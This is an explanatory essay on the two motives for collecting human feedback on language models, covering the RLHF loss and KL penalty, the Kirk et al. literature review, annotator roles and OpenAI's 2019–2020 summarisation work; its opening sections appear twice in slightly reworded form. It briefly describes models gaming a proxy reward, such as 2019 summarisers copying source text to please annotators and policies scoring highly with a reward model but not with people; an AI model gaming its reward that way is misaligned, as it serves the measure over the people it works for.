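# Value alignment and capability improvement as reasons for collecting human feedback on language models

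## Two reasons for collecting human feedback

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of text. Prediction alone does not make it a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model trained only to predict text, responding to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an order on faith-based charities and a deadline in a gambling law. A model with further training answered in two plain sentences.

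Human feedback is one of the main inputs to that further training. Annotators read a model's answers and may choose the better of two, rate or correct an answer, comment on it, or write a sample answer of their own. Developers use this feedback to train or test the model.

Researchers collect human feedback on language models for two main reasons. One is value alignment, which means making the model's text socially or ethically acceptable, for example free of abuse. The other is capability improvement, such as better summaries, clearer answers or livelier conversation, for which no automatic measure is good enough to train on. Researchers can use the same annotators, ask them the same question and apply the same mathematics for either reason, which is a large part of why the two are hard to distinguish.

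### From a choice to a training signal

*ROUGE*, long the standard automatic measure of summary quality, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation, explains that many different texts can serve the same purpose, so overlap with one of them is a poor guide to quality, and a worse one once developers train a model to maximise that overlap.

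People can give feedback in several forms, which the survey illustrates with small examples. An annotator might score a translation 0.7 out of 1, write "Misses the ethical concerns" under a summary that left out half of its source, or rank one explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old above another. Comments contain the most information but are awkward to train on. Rankings contain little information, but they tend to be easier to collect than scores, and they became the usual form of feedback.

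The best-known way to train a model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a version for summarizing online posts. The researchers started with a model already trained on human-written summaries, then repeated three steps. First, annotators compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. Finally, they trained the first model to write summaries that the reward model would score highly.

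The reward model takes a post and a summary and gives out one number. Call the post $x$, the summary that the annotator chose $y_w$, the one that lost $y_l$, and the score $r$. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

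The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two summaries score the same, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. If the reward model puts the first summary 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose that summary and 1.31 when the annotator chose the other. In the second case, training adjusts the two scores to better match the annotator's choice. The loss is larger for more confident mistakes, reaching about 3.05 when the wrong summary leads by 3 points.

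The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A summary that scores 2.0 has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred to a summary of the same post that scores zero.

In the last step the language model writes summaries, receives a score for each one, and changes little by little so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. This is reinforcement learning, training by reward instead of by example. The reward has a second part, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

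$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would write summary $y$ for post $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a summary with a score of 2.0 and a log ratio of 5 has a full reward of 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A log ratio of 5 means the new model is about 148 times as likely as the starting model to write that summary. A plainer summary with a score of 1.8 and a log ratio of 1 has a higher full reward of 1.7.

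According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from producing only one narrow kind of output and keeps its text close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters because the reward model approximates the annotators' judgments, so a model trained to score well can produce text that the reward model rates highly but people would not.

Neither formula depends on what the annotators had in mind. The reward model learns to score whatever distinguishes the summaries they chose, such as greater accuracy or fewer insults. The motive for collecting feedback affects the data through the question annotators are asked, the instructions they are given and the choice of annotators.

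RLHF is now only one part of a model's later training. Lambert describes three parts: fine-tuning on sample answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a sum or runs a piece of code. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of the preference stage, developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. According to Lambert, the preference stage mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability, while developers use verifiable rewards wherever a program can check the answer. This narrows the second reason for collecting human feedback, improving capability, because developers have less need for human judgments on those tasks.

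### What researchers said they wanted

The fullest record of these motives comes from Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. They searched the anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics and the language section of a large preprint server for titles containing at least two words from a list that included "feedback", "preferences", "moral", "ethic" and "harm". The search closed on 17 February 2023 and found 187 matches, or 175 without duplicates. Two of the researchers read each abstract and introduction. They kept a paper if its aim was to adapt AI systems to human preferences or values, it dealt mainly with language, and it contained an experiment, a dataset or a model. They agreed on 82% of a shared batch of 70 papers.

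This left 57 papers, and following up references added 38, for a total of 95. Fourteen mainly evaluated models, and nine predicted people's preferences or values from material such as social media posts. The other 72 papers trained models, which were large language models in 50 papers and older kinds of system in 22. The two readers filled in a form for each paper, recording its goal, how that goal was defined, who gave the feedback and how the model learned from it.

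Kirk and colleagues found two groups of motives among the 50 papers on large language models. The first group concerned value alignment. Some of its goals were very broad, such as "pro-social" text or a "positive impact on society". Others were narrower, such as less toxic or offensive language, more safety, sound handling of moral situations, and political balance. Most papers with these goals assumed that the values were more or less universal, though a few aimed at a particular group or culture.

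The second group collected feedback to make models more capable, especially where there was no clear metric or programmed reward. The usual goal was "high-quality" or "human-preferred" output, but the reviewers complain that the papers seldom discussed why this mattered or whether people agreed on what counts as high quality. More specific goals included less repetition, more coherence, more engaging conversation, better factual support, correct code, and text tailored to individual users.

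The reviewers concede that the boundary between the two motives is not clear-cut. Their form recorded motives as free text, so the two groups are based on their reading of their own notes, and they published no count for either. The 82% agreement concerned which papers to include, not which motive a paper had. Five papers appear as examples of both motives. One is the paper on LaMDA, a Google chatbot, whose developers wanted safe replies and also interesting and well-grounded ones. Another, by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, used one set of training methods to reduce toxic text and to improve computer code, with automatic scores standing in for human judges. The reviewers also cite the popular trio of "helpful, honest and harmless" as a deliberate mixture of the two motives. Since a project can have both motives to different degrees, it seems best not to treat them as separate categories for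 sorting papers.

*Bridging the Gap* makes nearly the same distinction. It divides the objectives of feedback into helpfulness, which includes nearly everything about performing a task well, and harmlessness, which covers toxic text and violations of norms. It reports that helpfulness was the more common objective. The similarity between the two surveys gives some support for the distinction, though they cover overlapping literature and take much of their vocabulary from the same few laboratories.

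By contrast, none of the 22 older papers in the review, which date from 2014 to 2019, sought to align models with human values. They dealt mostly with translation and dialogue, and their goals included preserving the original writer's personality in a translation and adapting a shopping assistant to its customer. Few asked people to judge a model's output. Some measured the output's similarity to existing human translations of TED talks or European Parliament speeches and treated the result as simulated feedback. Others inferred approval from the sentiment or length of a user's reply.

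This finding covers only 22 training papers. By 2017 other teams were already trying to detect moral values in social media posts, but the review classifies that work as prediction. The review also leaves out the large literature on fairness and bias, which could clearly be counted as work on values, because including it would have made the project unmanageable. However, the search terms included "moral", "ethic" and "value", so the search had a fair chance of finding any older papers that mentioned such aims in their titles.

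The review covers research up to early 2023, and its search closed before DPO appeared. It includes only papers in English, and only 21 of the 50 on large language models had clearly passed peer review. It can show what researchers wrote while the practice was taking shape, but not how common each motive is now.

### Preference and value

In ordinary speech, a value matters more than a preference. A person may prefer short emails and value honesty, and would mind more if an assistant got honesty wrong. Kirk and colleagues start from this distinction and find that the papers do not follow it. Different authors used "preference" to mean usefulness for a further end, a taste in style, or principles of behaviour. They used "value" to mean things worth having in themselves or for their results, acceptable social conduct, or decisions unlikely to do harm. Principles of behaviour and acceptable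 social conduct are nearly the same thing, but the first was called a preference and the second a value.

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, draw a different line, between preferences and values. A preference is implicit in what people choose and has not been written down. A value is a stated principle about what is good or bad, or what one ought to do, which developers can give the model directly. The distinction depends much more on how developers express a goal than on its moral weight, so the two surveys can classify the same goal differently. Yao and colleagues give "no offensive content" as an example of a generic preference, whereas Kirk and colleagues place the reduction of offensive language under value alignment. Yao and colleagues count helpfulness among human values, as part of the helpful, honest and harmless trio, whereas Kirk and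 colleagues treat the trio as a mixture in which helpfulness is the practical half.

Some of the confusion comes from loose writing, but I doubt that more precise definitions would remove all of it, because a comparison does not record why a person chose one response over another.

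## Two reasons for collecting human feedback

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make it a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model that had not yet had further training. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly named George W. Bush, but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an order on faith-based charities and a deadline in a gambling law. A model with further training answered in two plain sentences.

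Human feedback is one of the main inputs to that further training. People called annotators judge what a model writes. They may choose the better of two answers, give a rating, correct the text, write a comment or supply a sample answer. Developers use this feedback to train or test the model.

Researchers collect human feedback on language models for two broad reasons. One is value alignment, which means making the model's text socially or ethically acceptable, for example free of abuse. The other is capability improvement, which means getting better summaries, clearer answers or livelier conversation, qualities that no automatic measure captures well enough to train on. Researchers can use the same annotators, the same question and the same mathematics for either purpose, which is a large part of why the two are hard to distinguish.

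### From a choice to a training signal

ROUGE, a common automatic measure of summary quality, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation, points out that many different texts can serve the same purpose, so overlap with one of them is often a poor guide to quality, especially once developers train a model to maximise that overlap.

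People can report their judgment in several forms. In the survey's examples, an annotator might give a translation a score of 0.7, or write "Misses the ethical concerns" under a summary that left out half of its source. Given two attempts at explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old, the annotator might rank A above B. Written comments hold more information than scores or rankings but are harder to train on. Comparisons became the usual form of feedback, and they tend to be easier to collect than scores, although they hold little information.

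The best-known way to train a model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for summarizing online posts. The researchers started with a model already trained on human-written summaries. Annotators compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. Next, they trained the first model to write summaries that the reward model would score highly. Developers can repeat these three steps.

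The reward model takes a post and a summary and gives out one number. Call the post $x$, the summary that the annotator chose $y_w$, the one that lost $y_l$, and the score $r$. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

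The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two summaries score the same, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. If the reward model puts the first summary 1 point ahead and the annotator chose it, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the second summary's score relative to the first's. A more confident mistake gives a larger loss, about 3.05 when the rejected summary leads by 3 points.

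The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A summary that scores 2.0 has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred to a summary of the same post that scores zero.

In the last step the language model writes summaries, receives a score for each one, and changes little by little so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. This is reinforcement learning, training by reward instead of by example. The reward has a second part, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

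$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would write summary $y$ for post $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the reward penalizes drift from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a summary has a score of 2.0 and a log ratio of 5, its full reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A log ratio of 5 means the new model is about 148 times as likely as the starting model to write that summary. A plainer summary with a score of 1.8 and a log ratio of 1 would get a higher full reward of 1.7.

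Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling into one narrow kind of output, and it keeps the model's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments, so a model trained to score well can start producing text that the reward model rates highly but people would not.

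Neither formula depends on what the annotators had in mind. The reward model learns to score accuracy if they chose the more accurate summary, or the absence of insult if they chose the less insulting one. The reason for collecting feedback affects the data through the question, the instructions and the choice of annotators.

RLHF is now only part of a model's later training. Lambert describes three parts: fine-tuning on sample answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a sum or runs a piece of code. Preference training also has variants, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference pairs. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain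 in capability, while verifiable rewards improve performance on tasks where a program can check the answer. This narrows capability improvement as a reason for collecting human feedback, because developers have less need for human judgements on those tasks.

### What researchers said they wanted

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) compiled a broad record of these motives in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. They searched the anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics and the language section of a large preprint server for titles containing at least two words from a list that included "feedback", "preferences", "moral", "ethic" and "harm". The search ended on 17 February 2023 and found 187 matches, or 175 without duplicates. Two of the researchers then read abstracts and introductions, and kept papers that sought to adapt AI systems to human preferences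 or values, dealt mainly with language, and contained an experiment, a dataset or a model. They agreed on 82% of the 70 papers that both reviewed.

This left 57 papers, and following up references added 38, for a total of 95. Fourteen mainly evaluated models, and nine predicted people's preferences or values from material such as social media posts. Of the other 72, 50 trained large language models and 22 trained older kinds of system. For each paper, the readers filled in a form on its goal, how it defined that goal, who gave the feedback and how the model learned from it.

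Kirk and colleagues found two groups of motives among the 50 papers on large language models. The first was value alignment. Some goals were very broad, such as "pro-social" text or a "positive impact on society". Others were narrower: less toxic or offensive language, more safety, sound handling of moral situations, and political balance. Most of these papers assumed that the values were more or less universal, though a few aimed at a particular group or culture.

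The second group collected feedback to make models more capable, especially at tasks that lacked a clear metric or programmed reward. The usual goal was "high-quality" or "human-preferred" output, and the reviewers complain that the papers contained little discussion of why this mattered or whether people agreed on what counts as high quality. Specific targets included less repetition, more coherence, more engaging conversation, better factual support, correct code, and text fitted to an individual user.

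The reviewers concede that the boundary between the two motives is not clear-cut, and they cite the popular trio of "helpful, honest and harmless" as a mixture. Their form recorded motives as free text, so the two groups are their reading of their own notes, and they give no count for either. The 82% agreement concerned which papers to include, not which motive a paper had. The review lists five papers as examples of both motives. One is the paper on LaMDA, a Google chatbot, whose developers wanted safe replies that were also interesting and well-grounded. Another, by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, applied the same training methods to toxic text and to computer code, with automatic scores in place of human judges. It seems best to treat the motives as aims that a project can combine in different amounts, rather than as categories for sorting papers.

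*Bridging the Gap* divides the objectives of feedback in nearly the same way, into helpfulness, which covers nearly everything about performing a task well, and harmlessness, which covers toxic text and violations of norms. It reports that helpfulness was the more common objective. The similarity between the two surveys gives the distinction some support, though they reviewed overlapping literature and *Bridging the Gap* took its two terms from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic.

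None of the 22 older papers in the review, which date from 2014 to 2019, aimed to align models with human values. Most were about translation or dialogue, with goals such as a translation that kept the original writer's personality or a shopping assistant that adapted to its customer. Few asked people to judge a model's output. Some measured how similar the output was to existing human translations of TED talks or European Parliament speeches and used the result as simulated feedback. Others treated the sentiment or length of a reply as a sign of approval.

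This finding covers 22 training papers, not all the research being done. By 2017 other teams were already trying to detect people's values in social media posts, which the review classifies as prediction. The review also leaves out the large literature on fairness and bias, which could easily be considered work on values, because including it would have made the project unmanageable. Still, the search terms included "moral", "ethic" and "value", so the search had a fair chance of finding older papers if their titles had mentioned such aims.

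The review covers the field up to early 2023. It includes only papers in English, and only 21 of the 50 on large language models had clearly passed peer review. DPO appeared after the search had closed. The review can show what researchers wrote while the practice was taking shape, but not how common each motive is now.

### Preference and value

In ordinary speech, a value matters more than a preference. A person may prefer short emails and value honesty, and would mind a dishonest assistant more than a long-winded one. Kirk and colleagues start from this distinction and find that the papers do not keep to it. Different authors used "preference" to mean usefulness for some further end, a taste in style, or principles of behaviour. They used "value" to mean things worth having in themselves or for their results, acceptable social conduct, or decisions unlikely to do harm. "Principles of behaviour"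 and "acceptable social conduct" mean nearly the same thing, but the first was given as a meaning of "preference" and the second as a meaning of "value".

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) instead distinguishes preferences from values. A preference is implicit in what people choose, whereas a value is a stated principle about what is good or bad, or what one ought to do. The difference lies largely in how developers express the goal, so the two surveys can classify the same goal differently. Yao and colleagues give "no offensive content" as an example of a generic preference, but Kirk and colleagues place the reduction of offensive language under value alignment. Yao and colleagues count helpfulness as a human value because it belongs to the helpful, honest and harmless trio, while Kirk and colleagues treat it as the practical half of a mixture of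 practical and value-based goals.

Loose writing causes some of the confusion, but clearer definitions would probably not remove all of it, because a comparison does not record why the annotator chose one reply over the other. Lambert gives an example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to stop overthinking it, and the other acknowledges the stress before suggesting a single practice run. An annotator who picks the second may like its tone, find its advice more useful, or believe that frightened people deserve kindness, and the resulting data point is the same in each case.

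### Two tools for reading a project

Researchers who want feedback have to decide what annotators will judge and who defines the terms. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) arrange these decisions in a grid in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They argue that "alignment" works like an empty signifier, a term from political theory for a word that nearly everyone approves of but each group defines in its own way.

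Annotators judge either a broad dimension, such as which answer is better overall, or a specific one, such as harmlessness. In either case, researchers can define the trait themselves and ask annotators to follow that definition (a prescriptive approach), or let annotators use their own understanding (a descriptive approach).

| | Prescriptive definition | Descriptive definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad dimension** | OpenAI's annotators chose the best summary, with written guidance on what makes a summary good | Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, choose the better of two models' answers by any standard they like |
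| **Specific dimension** | LaMDA's annotators judged safety by objectives that Google derived from its AI principles | People hired to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic's models decided for themselves what was harmful |

Projects with different motives can fall in the same cell of the grid. OpenAI's WebGPT, which answers questions with the help of web pages, shares a cell with LaMDA's safety work, although WebGPT's main goal was informative answers. OpenAI gave its contractors a video and detailed instructions to make their comparisons as unambiguous as possible.

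A broad question can bring out qualities that the researchers had not thought of, but it does not record why annotators chose one text over another, and they may fall back on shortcuts such as favouring the longer one. A specific question suits a model with a narrow, known use. Researchers can use prescriptive definitions if they want the data to reflect one belief and regard disagreement as error, or descriptive definitions if they want to learn how people differ. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that real projects do not fit neatly into these categories. For example, LaMDA's guidelines also told annotators to use their common sense. Detailed instructions have not reliably produced high agreement.

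Descriptive definitions depend heavily on who the annotators are, but annotator groups are often small and poorly documented. In most of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 100 people gave feedback or evaluated the results. Five people supplied half of the feedback for WebGPT. Only nine of the 50 teams training large language models documented their annotators well.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, each giving a different reason why their judgment should count. In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them whenever they disagree. In the second, annotators give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes, so ignoring them would be irrational. In the third, annotators have the authority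 to settle what the system should do, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken. The role annotators are given affects nearly every practical decision.

| Role | Recruitment | Instructions | Checking | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own answers, or agreement among annotators | A single majority label is usually enough |
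| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Ask whether the output is true, given what the annotator knows | Agreement among annotators | A single majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Ask whether most people would find the output offensive | Neither designers' answers nor agreement | The share of annotators on each side |
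| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask whether the system should be able to produce the output | Neither designers' answers nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The last two columns follow from what disagreement means in each role. When a question has a factual answer, a majority vote is more accurate than one annotator. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. When the target is a community's opinion, the split in votes is part of what the data should record. Suppose ten annotators compare two answers and six find A less offensive. If the training data includes all ten votes, the reward model's loss for that pair is smallest when A scores about 0.4 points higher than B, which corresponds to a 60% chance that A is chosen. If the data includes only the majority's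 verdict, the four dissenting votes are lost and the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows.

Authority is the hardest of the roles to find in practice. Coyne thinks that annotators could have it if they were a random or representative group, a kind of "mini-legislature", and if the developer agreed to abide by their decisions. The developer hires the annotators and writes the questions, which might seem to undermine their authority, but Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that operate at arm's length from them. This shows that such authority is possible, though Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly agree to be bound. In jury learning, one of Coyne's examples of the role, the developer picks which groups decide and in what proportion, so it seems doubtful that the jury binds the developer.

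Some combinations of annotator roles are self-defeating. For example, a company cannot treat annotators as independent representatives of the public and also dismiss those who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions do less obvious damage. One annotator guesses at company policy, another follows their conscience, a third imagines what the average user would want, and the reward model is trained on the mixture. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. A company that advertises annotators' independent judgment but keeps control may also appear to have given them responsibility that it still holds.

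Coyne proposes splitting the task and giving each part its own pipeline. Developers could decide matters of style themselves, consult a community about what offends it, put questions about drug dosage to people with relevant knowledge, and let a representative body settle how a model handles political controversy. This division also differs from the one between values and capability, since questions about offensiveness and dosage both call for evidence, though of different kinds. It leaves open how to weigh the parts against each other when a more useful answer is also more offensive. Coyne responds that someone must make this judgment too, as a designer, a witness or an authority.

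## Summarisation at OpenAI, 2019 to 2020

Summarisation is the clearest case of using human feedback in place of a missing metric. Readers can often tell which of two summaries is better, but researchers have struggled to write a program that can. OpenAI therefore tried training models on people's choices between summaries. Its 2019 model mostly copied from the source text. The 2020 attempt went much better, apparently in large part because the researchers worked hard to bring annotators' judgements in line with their own.

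### What ROUGE counts

Human judging is slow, which is why an automatic score was so attractive. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even simple manual scoring for the Document Understanding Conference, a large evaluation of summarising systems, would take over 3,000 hours. The basic version of ROUGE, called ROUGE-N, replaces the judges with a count of runs of N consecutive words:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{runs of } N \text{ words in the reference that also occur in the summary}}{\text{runs of } N \text{ words in the reference}}$$

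In Lin's example, the reference reads "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares one of the reference's three two-word runs, "the gunman", so its ROUGE-2 score is one third. "The gunman kill police" also scores one third, although it reverses who killed whom. Another version, ROUGE-L, counts the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It correctly scores the first sentence higher, at 0.75 to 0.5, but it also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", which has the facts right.

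In Lin's tests on 100-word summaries of single articles from 2002, ROUGE had a correlation of up to 0.99 with human scores. The correlation was often much lower for summaries of several articles at once, at around 0.5 for ROUGE-L in two of the three years when there was a single reference. Even the high correlations are weaker evidence for ROUGE than they seem, because they compare the average scores of whole systems, not the scores of individual summaries. The judges were also scoring how much of a human-written summary's content each system had covered, which is close to what ROUGE counts and leaves out whether the summary reads well.

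The gap matters more once developers train on the score. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward for a model that summarised news articles. The model's ROUGE-L score rose from 35.5 to 39.1, but people who rated 100 of its summaries from 1 to 10 gave it 4.18 for readability, against 6.76 for the same model without the ROUGE training. One summary of a motor-racing story broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the more readable versions. Mixing the ROUGE reward with ordinary training on human-written summaries raised readability to 7.04, so ROUGE could help as a training signal if other training kept the sentences whole.

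ROUGE is still the usual measure. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of the recent summarisation papers it surveyed. The same study scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same document, and the ROUGE-L averages on three datasets were only about 25 to 29 out of 100. With one reference per document, swapping it for another equally plausible one could change which system scored highest. Some developers now use a language model as the judge. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures, these judges agree with people more than the older scores do, but the correlations are still low to moderate.

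### The smart copiers of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks where good examples are scarce and "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". They cited the ROUGE result of Paulus and colleagues as a reason. They used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Reddit writers often end a long post with a one-line "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and these lines served as the reference summaries for the posts.

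Annotators hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a text with four summaries and picked the best. In an earlier version, they rated summaries from 1 to 10, but good annotators used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Under the short instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information not in the text. The main models used 60,000 of these four-way comparisons, most of them collected during training.

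Annotators preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which worried the researchers. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because they selected what to copy. On news, the summary began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also skipped preambles, which makes this result less impressive. A baseline that took the first three sentences, with no learning, beat the trained model on both datasets.

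ROUGE scores ranked the models in nearly the opposite order. The copying model scored below a model trained on human-written summaries in the ordinary way, whereas annotators preferred the copier on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. The annotators had some reason to prefer it, because its summaries were more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copier got 26 right on Reddit and 29 on news, against 8 and 19 for the ordinary model, which often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The annotators' instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying was a safe way to please them.

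Annotators rejected the human-written summaries, although the researchers considered them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's own account of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), attributes this to the annotators' wish to work quickly, which they could do by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

Later evidence supports this for Reddit but only partly for news. In 2019 annotators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the writer's own summary 97% of the time. In the 2020 project, which used different procedures, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly on Reddit. On news, their annotators still preferred the first three sentences, and the researchers mostly agreed after examining 20 comparisons where the copied sentences had won by a wide margin. In 13 the reference summary had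 left out a key point, and in 10 it contained facts that were not in the article. The likely cause is that the reference summaries were highlights from the news sites, written for people who had already read the headline. Some of the annotators' preference for copied sentences in 2019 was therefore probably a reasonable response to poor reference summaries.

### Bringing annotators into line

Agreement between the researchers and Scale's annotators on Reddit summaries was low in 2019, but the paper gives two figures for it. The main text gives 46%, compared with about 60% among the researchers themselves and 25% for random choices among four options. A table in the appendix gives 38%, and 46% for agreement between pairs of annotators. The main text's figure appears to come from the wrong row of that table, so 38% is the safer one, with an uncertainty of 5 points either way.

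For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues switched from collecting judgments during training to collecting them in large batches, which gave them time to check quality. They did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. New annotators received paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They stayed on only if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Annotators had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

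Annotators now compared two summaries instead of four. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. The instructions described a good summary as a shorter text with the essence of the original, and listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top:

1. Essence: it represents the post well.
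2. Clarity: a reader can follow it easily.
3. Accuracy: its information matches the post.
4. Purpose: it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it sounds like the post.

According to the instructions, there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and annotators would learn how to do it through practice and feedback. Annotators disagreed over one of the paper's examples, in which a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but wrongly stated that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate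 one.

On a test set, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The two projects' agreement rates are not directly comparable, because people are more likely to agree by chance when choosing between two options than among four.

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 50% |
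| Researcher and annotator | 38% (46% in the main text) | 77% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |

A rough correction is to rescale each figure so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The researchers' agreement with each other then hardly changes, from (61 − 25) / 75 = 0.48 to (73 − 50) / 50 = 0.46. Their agreement with annotators rises from 0.17 to 0.54, or from 0.28 if the main text's 46% is correct. The annotators had come much closer to the researchers' way of judging summaries, though the task was no less subjective than before. The 77% is also a favourable figure, because it covers only comparisons between summaries by one model and excludes cases where someone had no preference. The researchers estimated 73% for all the training data.

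The training data contained 64,832 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on them wrote summaries that annotators preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, and 45% of its summaries received the top score for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. The gains were largest in coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes.

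This is strong evidence that the feedback improved the summaries, but weaker evidence that collecting comparisons was the best use of the money. The comparisons took annotators thousands of hours. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to put similar effort into collecting excellent human-written summaries and then train a model on them, but they decided this was too expensive.

The reward model also detected a kind of mistake that ROUGE misses. Given a summary and a copy with the people's roles reversed, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. ROUGE became less informative as the summaries improved. When an imitation-trained model wrote both summaries in a pair, the one with the higher ROUGE score was the one annotators preferred about 57% of the time. When the model trained on feedback wrote both, this fell to about 50%, the same as chance, while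 the reward model's scores matched the annotators' preferences 62% of the time.

### Length

The feedback models wrote longer summaries than people did, and longer summaries have more room for important information, so the annotators might have been rewarding length. Stiennon and colleagues had limited this problem by keeping only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but their models still tended to write summaries near the upper end of that range.

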